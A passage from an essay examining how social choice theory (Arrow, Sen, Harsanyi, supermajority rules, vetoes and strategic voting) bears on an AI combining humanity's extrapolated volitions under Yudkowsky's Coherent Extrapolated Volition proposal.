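The same is true of Ben's scores, so their choices don't show how many of Ann's units equal one of Ben's. Dai accepted that a brain might use one particular set of numbers internally, but thought it morally indefensible to combine people's preferences using those numbers. Someone whose neurons happened to fire twice as fast for everything would count twice as much. Muehlhauser replied that he did not know how to solve this problem and that it was beyond the scope of his post.

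### What each kind of information allows

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal preferences alone do not avoid Arrow's result. His framework, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replaces each person's ranking with scores and specifies which comparisons between those scores are meaningful.

Measuring strength within each person is not enough, as a single pair of futures shows. Suppose Ann scores L at 10 and W at 9. Under independence, the rule can use only these two of her scores when it compares L with W. But if her unit and zero point are arbitrary, we can multiply her scores by 100 and subtract 900, and the new scores, 100 and 0, represent the same preferences. Only the ranking of L above W stays the same. The gap between L and W is large or small only relative to some third option, such as K, and under independence the rule can't use her score for K. The rule therefore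 has to work from rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

Comparisons between people change the result:

| What the scores show | Can a rule meet Arrow's conditions? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | No | |
| Each person's ranking and strength of preference | No | |
| Rankings, and who is better off than whom | Yes | Choose the future whose worst-off person is best off |
| Strength of preference in a unit common to everyone | Yes | Choose the future with the highest total |
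| Rankings, and whether each person is above a fixed line | Yes | Choose the future with the fewest people below the line |

The third row shows that a rule can avoid Arrow's result without information about how strong preferences are, as long as we can compare how well off different people are. Someone who cares only about the worst off needs to know who that is, but not how much anyone gains or loses.

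Adding up strengths requires a different comparison, of how much each person would gain. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), the economist John Harsanyi gives the example of having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wanting to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. He has to compare his friends' gains from the ticket, but he does not need to know which of them is happier overall.

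In the three-group example, suppose everyone places their middle future exactly halfway between the other two, so that each person's scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. The totals for every hundred people depend on how much each group's units count:

| How much each person counts | L | W | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 52.5 | 55 | 42.5 |
| The 40 per cent group double | 92.5 | 75 | 42.5 |
| The 25 per cent group double | 65 | 55 | 67.5 |

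The totals give a consistent ranking under each of these sets of weights, so the cycle is gone. But each of the three futures wins under one of the sets, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

### The theorem raised against CEV

The 2013 post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* responded to Muehlhauser with a theorem from Schmeidler and Kalai's *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1977). The theorem confirmed Samuelson's conjecture that Arrow's result extends to cardinal preferences of the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind, for both individuals and society. The extension fails without an additional condition, continuity.

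The post concluded that CEV would need a model of human preferences without a continuity axiom. This seems to confuse two conditions with the same name. Continuity in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory concerns how one person ranks gambles, while the theorem's condition, as a commenter called Nisan explained, applies to the rule for combining people's preferences. It requires that a tiny change in those preferences not make the result jump. Using a different model of each person would therefore not remove the difficulty.

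Yudkowsky asked in the comments what would go wrong if everyone had a utility function, meaning a set of scores like Ann's, and you added them up. Nisan answered that in the theorem, the unit and zero point of each person's scores are arbitrary. Before adding the scores, the AI would have to choose one version for each person, for example by setting everyone's least favourite option to 0. Any such method must either make sudden jumps or give different answers when some options are left out.

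Qiaochu Yuan gave the same diagnosis and said that the theorem does not apply if the numbers themselves are meaningful. The concern then is "utility monsters", whose preferences are so strong that they outweigh everyone else's. Yuan also questioned the definition of continuity, under which complete indifference is not close to any other preference, however weak. A more natural definition might treat someone who barely cares about the options as similar to someone who doesn't care at all.

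In Yuan's view, a theorem by Harsanyi was more relevant to CEV than Arrow's.

### What Harsanyi proved

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi argued that the overall good is a sum of individual utilities. Hilary Greaves sets out his theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. It has three assumptions:

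- Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility theory, so it depends on the average of the scores, weighted by their probabilities.
- The overall ranking of gambles also follows expected utility theory.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall score must then be a weighted sum of everyone's scores, with positive weights.

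To see why, suppose that Ann and Ben are the only people. Two gambles that are equally good for both of them must be equally good overall, so the overall score of a gamble depends only on Ann's expected score and Ben's. Suppose a fair coin decides between two futures. The coin toss scores exactly halfway between the two futures for Ann, for Ben and overall, because all three rankings follow expected utility theory. With a biased coin, the score lies some other fraction of the way between them, and that fraction is the same for all three. The overall score can depend on Ann's and Ben's in this way only if it is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

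This is a strong reason for an AI to add up utilities if it is to respect unanimous preferences and handle risk consistently. But Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. An AI that counted Ann's scores ten times as much as Ben's would satisfy every assumption. Harsanyi could still write the result as a plain sum, because multiplying all of Ann's scores by ten describes her preferences equally well, but the unequal weights would then be hidden in her units. Greaves accepts the criticism that the theorem establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

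The freedom to choose weights also explains why Harsanyi's theorem does not conflict with those of Sen and of Schmeidler and Kalai. Harsanyi considered a single profile, and for any one profile, many weights are suitable. The other theorems concern a rule that must handle every possible profile. Such a rule needs a method of choosing the weights, and independence prevents that method from using the rest of each person's preferences.

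Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that scores based on gambles may not measure how good an outcome is for someone. Ann might think W is only halfway between K and L, but still prefer W to most gambles between them because she dislikes risk. Greaves replies that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one exact measure, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose this one. Even if she is right that the dispute is about words, an AI's designers would still have to decide which numbers to add. In the three-group example, L wins if the 40 per cent group counts double. But if that group's members scored W at 0.9 instead of 0.5, W's total would rise from 75 to 107 and W would beat L.

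Harsanyi thought that rationality required equal weights. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, someone judging impartially should imagine having an equal chance of being in any individual's place. The value of that gamble is the average of everyone's utilities. But to calculate the average, the judge has to compare being Ann in one future with being Ben in another, which already requires a common scale.

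### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

One simple way to get a common scale is to score everyone's best option at 1 and their worst at 0, so that each person has the same range. Suppose two people score a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, while a third scores b at 1, c at 0.5 and a at 0:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second person | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Third person | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
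| Total | 2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

Option b wins by 2.8 to 2, which seems reasonable, since the first two people lose very little by getting b instead of a. Suppose c then turns out to be impossible and the AI removes it. For the first two people, b is now the worst option, so its score drops from 0.9 to 0. The third person still scores b at 1 and a at 0. Option a therefore wins by 2 to 1, although nobody has changed their mind and c was never going to win.

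The same thing can happen while c remains available. If the first two people came to like c slightly more than b, so that c fell halfway between b and a, they would score a at 1, c at 0.5 and b at 0. The totals would be 2 for a, 1.5 for c and 1 for b. Their preference between a and b would be as weak as before, but the AI would now treat it as their strongest, which violates independence.

An AI could set the ends of the scale using every conceivable future, including ones that will never happen, so that the scale doesn't change whenever an option disappears. It would then have to decide which futures are conceivable. If it included worse and worse torments, the differences between ordinary futures would shrink on the scale for everyone who feared those torments, so people who feared them less would gain influence over matters unrelated to torment.

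Discussing such scales in *Aggregating extended preferences* (2016), Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman point out that more can be at stake for one person than for another. Kate may care far more about ice cream flavours than John does, but if flavours are the only options, a scale from 0 to 1 treats the difference between best and worst as equally important to both. If the scale covers every conceivable option, it is less obvious that people can differ in how much is at stake for them overall, but the scale would still rule out such differences by definition.

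Expensive tastes are also a problem. If one person is content with cheap food and another is satisfied only by caviar, the scale treats them as equally well off when each gets what they like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is not obviously fair to the person with modest tastes.

Other scales can produce different winners. Suppose 48 people score future p at 1 and futures q, r and s at 0, while 52 people score q at 1, r at 0.9, and p and s at 0. On the scale from 0 to 1, q beats p by 52 to 48. An AI could instead divide each person's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. This increases the scores of the 48 people slightly more than those of the 52, and p beats q by about 111 to 109. Greaves and Lederman mention that Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have argued for a scale of this kind, though for a different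 problem. Without an argument that one scale is best, the choice between them is arbitrary.

### Could idealized people agree on a scale?

Harsanyi thought that much of the difficulty in comparing different people's utility comes from ignorance. In his view, people's utility functions differ because of their genes, education and experience. If we knew all of these and the psychological laws that connect them to utility, we could work out how much anyone would gain from anything. The resulting formula, which he called an extended utility function, is the same for everyone and takes a person's circumstances and psychological characteristics as inputs. We have only poor estimates of it, so we make mistakes, especially about people from cultures very different from our own, but he did not think these mistakes make our comparisons meaningless.

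If Harsanyi is right, extrapolation could help a great deal. Under the "knew more" clause, everyone would know the psychological laws, and idealized people would then agree about who gains most. In the case he found hardest, Harsanyi imagines people who say they greatly enjoy a very esoteric kind of abstract art that does not move him, and he may have no way to tell whether they are deceiving themselves. Extrapolation could help here too, because it should remove self-deception.

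But a complete description of two minds might still not contain a common unit. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends comparing utility between people using Francis Edgeworth's just perceivable increment, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. One could count how many of these increments each person would gain. Brain research might be able to measure this unit, but using it means deciding that one increment matters equally in everyone. It also measures happiness, while people's wishes for the distant future are often about other things.

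Another approach is to ask people to make the comparisons. Someone has *extended preferences* if she can rank positions within futures as well as the futures themselves. For example, she might prefer being Agnes and eating meat to being Brandon and eating meat. If everyone had the same extended preferences, the AI could use them to compare Agnes with Brandon. Harsanyi and other early supporters of this approach believed that everyone does have the same ones.

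Greaves and Lederman report that more recent supporters increasingly accept that people's extended preferences can differ. The AI would then also need a rule for combining these preferences, and Arrow's problem would return. For example, suppose Ann would be free but poor, Ben would be comfortable but ignorant, and Cara would be learned but closely supervised. If 40, 35 and 25 per cent of people rank these lives in the same pattern as L, W and K, majorities would judge that Ann is better off than Ben, Ben is better off than Cara, and Cara is better off than Ann.

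Greaves and Lederman prove that relaxing Arrow's social ordering condition, to allow that some lives cannot be compared, does little to avoid this problem. They consider rules that satisfy independence, respect unanimous preferences and treat people alike. They also require that if one life is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. If people could rank any four lives from some large set in any order, any such rule gives everyone a veto over comparisons within that set. If even one person ranks Ben's life above Ann's, the rule cannot put Ann's above Ben's.

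The proof follows Arrow's until the step that divides decisive groups into smaller ones. If some lives may be incomparable, the division can stop at a group of several people who must all agree and who each have a veto. Because the rule treats people alike, that group must include everyone.

With so many vetoes, the AI could compare very few people. Greaves and Lederman point out that a single rational, well-informed person who regards education as harmful would prevent the rule from ranking a more educated life above an otherwise equal but less educated one. They expect that for almost any two lives, at least two people in any medium-sized country would disagree about which is better.

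Their argument is especially relevant to extrapolated volition because it concerns idealized preferences. They assume that the people whose preferences are combined are rational, but doubt that rationality would make those preferences much more alike. Rationality in the ordinary sense requires a person's preferences to be consistent with each other, but does not specify which life they should prefer. A stronger notion could exclude some preferences, but it would conflict with the idea that people's own preferences determine what is good for them.

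Yudkowsky's clauses about self-improvement and growing up together go further than this kind of rationality, so they might bring people's extended preferences closer together. But the designers would need a reason to expect this in advance, as with preferences over futures.

Measuring the strength of extended preferences does not help either. Suppose Ann thinks Ben would gain twice as much as Cara from some change, and Ben thinks he would gain half as much as Cara. Each can express this view in numbers, but adding up the numbers requires knowing how many units on Ann's scale equal one on Ben's, which is the same problem that extended preferences were supposed to solve.

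Greaves and Lederman think the best response is to give up independence. They suggest looking for a version of the Kemeny–Young rule that works with strengths. The original rule chooses the ranking that reverses as few of people's pairwise preferences as possible. They see less point in a Borda count of extended preferences, because anyone willing to rely on positions in a ranking could use people's ordinary rankings instead. They have not found a complete solution, and they doubt for other reasons that extended preferences can explain comparisons between people at all.

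### Minds that increase their own weight

If the AI found a unit inside people's minds, people could gain influence by modifying their own minds. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post, roystgnr, imagined someone who modifies himself so that all his utilities are a hundred times larger. His choices would stay the same, because every option would still compare with the others as before, but he would have a hundred times as many "votes" in any collective decision. In the 2013 discussion, gwern compared the incentive to become a utility monster to the incentive to stuff ballot boxes. Yuan imagined someone brainwashing a group of people into having certain values and then turning them into utility monsters.

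This differs from lying about one's preferences, because the modified person really would have the larger utilities, and an AI that read minds perfectly would find them. The AI could refuse to count changes that people made after a certain date, but extrapolation also changes people. Under the clause "were more the people we wished we were", someone who wished to care more deeply about everything would do so. The AI would have to decide whether her greater passion was part of her extrapolated volition or just a change in the scale of her utilities.

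The scale from 0 to 1 removes the advantage of multiplying everything by a hundred, but people can still gain by changing the relative sizes of their preferences. In the example with a, b and c, the first two people scored b at 0.9, and b won. If they became less willing to compromise and came to find b as bad as c, they would score it at 0, and their favorite, a, would win by 2 to 1.

The designers therefore face a trade-off. If the AI uses people's utilities without rescaling them, whoever has the largest ones can dominate its choices. If it rescales everyone's to the same range, its choice between two futures can depend on a third, which violates independence, a condition that Yudkowsky was willing to give up.

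Yudkowsky also gave an example of why the scale matters. He imagined trading with an AI that wants only paperclips. If the terms gave the AI a star's worth of paperclips for every small, happy being he gained, he would want to refuse, even if he came out ahead. He suggested that the scale might instead be based on each side getting its way over equal amounts of matter. This would stop someone from gaining influence just by having larger utilities, but it assumes that each side has an equal claim to matter, which is a moral judgement rather than a measurement of how strongly anyone wants something.

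### Measuring strength from choices

Methods for training AI systems already estimate strength of preference. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues use such estimates to design systems that maximize total welfare. Like Ge and colleagues, they assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features.

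Their main idea is to describe an AI by its *impact*. For each choice between two options, they subtract one half from the AI's probability of picking the first option, then multiply the result by the difference between the two options' features. The impact is the average of these products over all the choices the AI will face. A person's gain or loss, compared with an AI that chooses at random, is the sum of each feature's impact multiplied by the weight that person gives the feature. The AI that maximizes total welfare makes each choice using a weighted average of everyone's feature weights.

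Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify a weighted sum, and they let the designer decide how much each person counts. But even if everyone counts equally, some people's estimated preferences are larger than others', because the size of a preference is estimated from how consistently a person chooses. In their model, someone who picks the option with more liberty 52 per cent of the time has a preference of about 0.1 for it, and someone who picks the option with more welfare 88 per cent of the time has a preference of about 2. If 90 people are like the first and 10 are like the second, the totals are 9 for liberty and 20 for welfare, so the option with more welfare is chosen even though 90 of the 100 people prefer the one with more liberty.

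This would be sensible if people chose inconsistently only when they cared little about the difference, but they may also do so because they are tired, distracted or confused. In one of the datasets, on who should receive a donated kidney, people changed their answer in 6.9 per cent of the comparisons they were shown again. When someone always makes the same choice, the choices alone set no upper limit on how strong the preference could be, and the estimate would grow without limit if the estimation method did not include a penalty to prevent it.

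The common scale matters less when people want roughly the same things. In the kidney data and the data on sharing out donated food, people differed mostly in the strength of their preferences, not the direction. Reweighting such people would change an AI's decisions very little. People disagreed more about direction in the other two datasets, which covered trolley problems and responses from language models. Among the 2,387 people who compared language model responses, some were worse off under the AI that produced the highest total welfare than under one that chose at random.

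The designer can protect these people by requiring that nobody does worse than under random choice. This condition works like the fixed line in Sen's framework. Checking it needs no common unit, because multiplying all of someone's scores by a hundred doesn't change whether she gains or loses, but the AI still needs a common unit to choose among the options that harm nobody. Protecting everyone also lowered average welfare, and most of the loss came from protecting a small number of people.

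A system could also ignore strength and use only which option each person prefers, so that nobody could gain from having larger utilities. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one such method, which follows a randomly chosen person's preference, can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total utility. This happens when a few people care a great deal about something and almost everyone else has a weak preference the other way. The losses in their four datasets were much smaller.

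Extrapolation would make it harder to measure strength in this way. Someone who knew more and thought for longer would make fewer careless or confused choices, and a fully consistent person would always pick the option she preferred. Someone who slightly preferred liberty would then choose it every time, and so would someone who passionately preferred it. Their choices between gambles could still show how much each cares about liberty compared with other things, but there would be no inconsistency left to put their preferences on a common scale.

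## What if the system acts only where volitions agree?

As Yudkowsky first described CEV, the AI would not act where people's extrapolated volitions disagree. It therefore would not have to compare every pair of futures, whereas a system that counts votes or adds up utilities has to compare even those that deeply divide people.

### Easier to block than to create

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, without strong disagreement from others. Coherence also depends on how clear people's wishes are, and two problems reduce clarity. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when the extrapolation gives someone only a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't.

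Yudkowsky wanted coherence to be easier to counter than to create, so opponents have the advantage, although muddled opposition counts for less than clear opposition. He also required less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

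Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the extrapolation as a whole is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely rather than guess.

These rules give up social ordering, because the AI does not rank futures on which volitions fail to cohere. Leaving two futures unranked is different from ranking them as tied. Suppose the AI ranked L and W as tied in the three-group example, then found a way to make W slightly better for everyone. A consistent ranking would have to put the improved W above L, although 65 per cent of people would still prefer L. If the AI had left L and W unranked, it could leave the improved W and L unranked too.

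Coherence depends partly on how strongly people feel, so the AI would still have to compare strength of feeling between people, which is difficult. A designer might hope to avoid this by having the AI use only people's rankings and refrain from acting whenever they conflict.

### Why everyone gets a veto

The simplest such rule ranks one future above another only if everyone prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Pareto dominance rule. It satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except that it leaves some pairs of futures unranked. The related Pareto extension rule ranks every pair by treating two futures as tied whenever people disagree about them, but these ties are not transitive. If Ann ranks the futures L, W, K from best to worst and Ben ranks them K, L, W, then L ties with K and K ties with W, but L ranks above W because both people prefer it.

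The strict preferences are still transitive, a property called *quasi-transitivity*. Losing full transitivity matters less than it may seem. Arrow's better reason for requiring a social ordering was to make the final choice independent of the path taken to it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Charles Plott showed in 1973 that a complete, quasi-transitive ranking is enough for this.

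The main drawback of both rules is that they settle very little. In the three-group example, people disagree about every pair of futures, so neither rule ranks any future above another. Among eight billion people, one person who wanted humanity to die out could stop the AI from ranking survival above extinction.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if a rule meets Arrow's other conditions and its ranking is complete and quasi-transitive, the rule must be an *oligarchy*. This means that some group gets its way whenever all its members agree, and each member can stop the collective from ranking any two futures against his or her own preference. Gibbard called these groups "liberum veto oligarchies", after the rule that let any deputy block the old Polish parliament. In 1984 John Weymark proved a similar result for rankings that are fully transitive but may leave some pairs unranked.

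The three rankings from the running example also explain this result. As in Arrow's proof, a group that prevails once against everyone else is decisive on every pair. Suppose two overlapping groups are both decisive, and people hold these rankings:

| Who | Ranking |
|---|---|
| People in both groups | L, W, K |
| People only in the first group | K, L, W |
| People only in the second group | W, K, L |
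| Everyone else | K, W, L |

Everyone in the first group prefers L to W, and everyone in the second prefers W to K. The collective ranking therefore has L above W and W above K, and so L above K. Only the people in both groups prefer L to K, so the overlap is decisive.

Repeating this step leads to the oligarchs, the people who belong to every decisive group. Each oligarch has a veto. If the others could overrule an oligarch such as Ann, there would be a decisive group without her, so she would not be an oligarch.

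Now suppose the rule treats people alike and any 75 per cent of them are decisive. Two groups of 75 per cent may overlap in only half the population, so that half is decisive. Another group of 75 per cent may include only half of those people, so a quarter of the population is decisive. A fourth group may include none of that quarter. The rule would then have to adopt a preference that nobody holds, even when everyone holds the opposite one. The same thing happens with any share below 100 per cent, so equal treatment makes everyone an oligarch. Greaves and Lederman ran into the same problem when they tried to compare people's lives.

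### Asking for more than a majority

A designer could give up quasi-transitivity as well and require only that the rule never produce a cycle. A high enough threshold achieves this without giving every individual a veto. In the three-group example, 65 per cent prefer L to W, 75 per cent prefer W to K and 60 per cent prefer K to L:

| Share required | Preferences the AI adopts | Futures that nothing beats |
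|---|---|---|
| More than 50 per cent | L over W, W over K, K over L | None |
| More than 64 per cent | L over W, W over K | L |
| More than two thirds | W over K | L and W |
| More than 75 per cent | None | L, W and K |

If more than two thirds must agree, the AI can conclude only that it should not choose K when W is available. It has no ranking of L against K or W.

A 64 per cent threshold removes the cycle, but the result is odd. An AI that started from K would move to W with the support of 75 per cent of people, then to L with the support of 65 per cent. It would stop there, although 60 per cent would rather have stayed at K.

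Such sequences can still occur when the threshold is above two thirds. If the three groups made up 40, 30 and 30 per cent of people, 70 per cent would prefer L to W, 70 per cent would prefer W to K, and 60 per cent would prefer K to L. The order of comparison could matter too. If the AI considers all three futures together, L rules out W and W rules out K, so only L is left. If it compares L with W first and discards W, nothing remains to rule out K.

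The threshold needed to prevent cycles rises with the number of options. With *m* options, the AI must require more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the people to agree, as John Ferejohn and David Grether showed in 1974. The threshold is more than two thirds for three options, 90 per cent for ten and 99.9 per cent for a thousand.

To see why this is enough, suppose ten futures formed a cycle in which more than 90 per cent of people supported each step. Fewer than 10 per cent would oppose any one step, so the opponents of all ten steps together would be fewer than 100 per cent. At least one person would therefore support every step, and her own preferences would be circular. MacIver (2017) explains in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?* that a lower threshold is not enough. If people are divided into ten equal groups, and each group's ranking starts one place further along the same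 circular list, each future beats the next by exactly 90 per cent to 10.

An AI comparing a very large number of futures would therefore need near-unanimity to rule out every cycle. But it might need only to find one future that no other beats. In 1979 Joseph Greenberg showed that when futures are points in a bounded space of *n* dimensions, any threshold above *n*/(*n* + 1) guarantees that such a future exists, however many futures there are. He assumed that preferences are continuous and convex, meaning roughly that no one ranks a mixture of two futures below both of them.

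In two dimensions, Greenberg's threshold is two thirds. Each vote in the chain that led Ann, Ben and Cara to a future they all disliked passed by exactly two to one. If the AI had required more than two thirds, it would have stayed where it started. But with 99 dimensions the threshold is 99 per cent, and humanity's possible futures probably differ in more than 99 ways.

### When 64 per cent is enough

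In Greenberg's worst case, equal numbers of people hold widely separated ideals. In two dimensions, a third of people have their ideal at each corner of a triangle. From any point, some small move gets closer to two of the corners, so two thirds of people support it. If people's ideals instead fill the triangle evenly, at most five ninths of people, or about 56 per cent, could favour any given move away from its centre.

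In *Aggregation and Social Choice*, the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff derive a general result from this difference. They show that, under certain conditions, no other option can beat the average person's favourite if a change requires 64 per cent of the vote. If people's ideals are spread evenly over a convex region, the exact bound in *n* dimensions is 1 − (*n*/(*n* + 1))ⁿ, which is 50 per cent in one dimension, 56 in two and 58 in three, and never exceeds 63.2 per cent.

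Their original 1988 version assumes that people prefer futures closer to their ideals. The later version also covers people who score futures on the same values but weigh those values differently, like the three people who disagreed about x, y and z. Both versions assume a population large enough to form a smooth distribution, and both restrict that distribution's shape. The 1988 version requires the density of people halfway between any two points to be at least the average of the densities at those points. The later version requires the halfway density only to be at least the geometric mean of the two densities (the square root of their product), which allows bell curves. Neither version allows separate clusters with empty space between them.

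Idealized volitions might have this shape if people kept the same basic values and differed only gradually in how they weighed them. But Armstrong's fundamentalist, utilitarian, Marxist and libertarian sound more like four clusters. Discussion among like-minded people could also draw those in the middle towards one cluster or another.

Clusters do not always cause trouble. If at least 36 per cent of people share exactly the same ideal, they can block a 64 per cent majority against it. In the three-group example, L survives at the 64 per cent threshold because it is the favourite of 40 per cent. The danger arises when there are several large clusters, none with 36 per cent of the population. The designers would have to rule out that case before running the extrapolation, or choose a higher threshold.

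Even when Caplin and Nalebuff's conditions hold, the AI may have many futures to choose from. Suppose people's ideals are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100. With a threshold of 64 per cent, no other point can beat any point from 36 to 64. An AI that acts only when enough people support a change would therefore stay at whichever of these points it started from.

### Is doing nothing neutral?

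A high threshold usually applies only to change, which gives an advantage to the default (whatever happens without a change). Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, call such a rule *asymmetrical*. The default can win with hardly any support, while its rivals need a large majority. They quote the political theorist Brian Barry's complaint: "It would be impossible to get the requisite majority for the status quo, either!"

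The three-group example has the same problem, and its result depends on the default as well as on people's preferences. Suppose the AI requires more than two thirds to agree before it changes the default. If the default is L, the AI keeps L, although 60 per cent prefer K. If the default is W, it keeps W, although 65 per cent prefer L. If the default is K, it moves to W, which more than two thirds prefer.

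A *symmetrical* rule would hold the default to the same standard and choose nothing if no option met it. Goodin and List prove that a rule for two options cannot combine three attractive features: letting minorities block either option, treating the options alike, and avoiding ties when one option has more votes. Suppose 60 per cent want a change, 40 per cent oppose it, and either side needs two thirds to win. Each side can block the other, so either the result must be a tie or the rule must favour one option.

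A committee can record a tie and ask somebody else to decide. Goodin and List suggest courts, or smaller communities that decide for themselves. They also describe a middle course for a mild medicine. The state could approve it if 90 per cent certain that it works, ban it if 90 per cent certain that it does more harm than good, and otherwise let shops sell it without official approval. But a person who wanted it banned would still not get their way. If the AI declares a tie between L and W, some outcome will still follow.

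There are still good reasons to favour a default. Criminal courts presume innocence because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. Similarly, an AI might do more damage by wrongly transforming the world than by wrongly waiting, especially if people could approve the change later. Extrapolations may also be mistaken. LessWrong's entry on CEV quotes Yudkowsky as saying that when extrapolation could reach several different results, the AI should keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself". People could then still work out the answer themselves.

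If the designers accept a bias towards some options, unanimity rule works on a larger class of preference domains than any other voting rule. Dasgupta and Maskin (1998) show this in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus*, where a rule works on a domain if it satisfies independence, respects unanimous preferences, treats people alike and gives a transitive ranking. These conditions don't require a rule to treat all the options alike, so unanimity rule can fall back on a default when people disagree.

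But waiting can also do harm. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky calls ageing one of the world's current background rules and the diametric opposite of what he would prefer. If humanity's volitions failed to cohere on whether to end ageing, an AI that held back would let everyone go on growing old and dying. Yudkowsky also expects future generations to condemn some practices that seem normal today, as we condemn slavery. Under a two-thirds threshold, a third of the population could keep such a practice going, and that third could include the people who benefit from it.

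Delay can also shift power. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, models a committee that votes repeatedly until one of two options wins the required majority, and each delay leaves members worse off. When the rule requires more than a simple majority, the power to choose moves from the median voter towards more extreme voters. An AI that kept a question open until people agreed might likewise favour those least willing to compromise.

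Even if making the AI more certain of being right were worth these drawbacks, it would not be a reason to choose two thirds in particular. In Goodin and List's model, if a question has a correct answer, the majority's lead in votes matters more than its percentage. Suppose each person independently has a 51 per cent chance of being right, and both answers seem equally likely at first. A lead of only 100 votes then makes the majority about 98 per cent likely to be right. Idealized people who had grown up together would not be independent, so their votes would be much weaker evidence, but that is no reason to choose two thirds either.

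It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a very powerful AI, since different versions of it would lead to different worlds. The AI could switch itself off, and somebody else might then build a more dangerous one. It could stay on and prevent only catastrophes, or divide resources equally and leave people to use their shares. A reader of Yudkowsky's wiki article makes a similar point by imagining himself as a world dictator who wants to be fair. He could redistribute everything equally or leave things as they are, and people could reasonably object to either.

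Inaction is closest to neutral when each person can have what they want without affecting others. Yudkowsky's example is pizza toppings, which an AI has no reason to standardize. If some people could live in a world like L and others in one like W, the AI would not need to choose between the two. But it would have to choose for everyone if people disagreed about whether anyone may create artificial minds, or about what to do with distant galaxies.

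### Yudkowsky's second thoughts

Yudkowsky recognized part of this problem before finishing the 2004 paper. He wrote in a later passage that his rules about coherence and influence would create too much inertia, because people might rarely agree enough to move far from the programmers' first design. That would give the programmers the special influence he wanted to deny them. He therefore demoted the rules to possible features of a pleasant world. They could still appear in the AI's starting procedure, but only if they did not make it too hard to change. He wanted a strong enough win to allow the procedure to be rewritten entirely, without a political compromise first.

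In his later wiki article, Yudkowsky keeps the idea of holding back, with some changes. If volitions conflict on some questions, the AI should ignore those. He suspects that if they conflict on everything, the designers have chosen a silly method of extrapolation. He warns them against trying a dozen methods until one seems to work, since its remaining flaws would probably be the ones they could not see.

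The article also gives an example in which holding back would be unhelpful. Two people ask for juice, and you can bring only one kind, but bringing nothing would leave both thirsty. If there is no kind they would both like, Yudkowsky suggests finding a juice that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flipping a coin or something similar to decide who wins.

Minorities can still block things they strongly oppose. Yudkowsky expects that few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide almost anything else, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. He also adds a veto for the people who contributed to building the AI, in case 90 per cent of humanity wanted a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. The contributors' combined extrapolated volition would approve or reject the result for all of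 humanity. If it rejected the result, the AI would try again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If it rejected the second result too, the AI would shut down. The veto protects against a terrible result, but the procedure no longer treats everyone equally.

The outcome can depend heavily on what happens if people fail to agree, as a note that Yudkowsky added in 2023 shows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed a "parliament" in which representatives of different moral theories bargain and use their limited influence on what matters most to them. In the original version, one participant would be randomly chosen as dictator if bargaining failed. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer.

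Suppose 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad for the others as a heaven would be good. If the other 99 per cent all wanted the same heaven, the random choice would still be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to each of them. They would do slightly better by accepting a future worth nothing to them, so the 1 per cent could demand almost everything. Yudkowsky agreed that this was enough reason to reject that starting point. If the AI did nothing when bargaining failed, and doing nothing was worth zero to everyone, the 1 per cent could no longer threaten the others with hell. But if every agreement had to be unanimous, they could still block heaven until the others gave them something in return.

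## Does strategic voting matter if volitions are read rather than reported?

People who sincerely want a hell for everyone else could use that wish to win concessions. If an AI had to take people's word for what they want, others could win the same concessions by pretending to share that wish. Ordinary voters face a milder temptation to lie, because ranking the options dishonestly sometimes gets them a better result.

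### When it pays to lie

In the three-group example, W wins under the Borda count, although it is the last choice of the 25 per cent who rank the futures K, L, W. L would win if their ranking changed to L, K, W, and they can get the same result by falsely claiming that it has. They prefer L to W, so they gain by lying. Not all of them have to lie, because L overtakes W once more than 5 per cent of the whole population does so. If they switch one at a time, one person's switch changes the winner, so even a single person can sometimes gain by lying.

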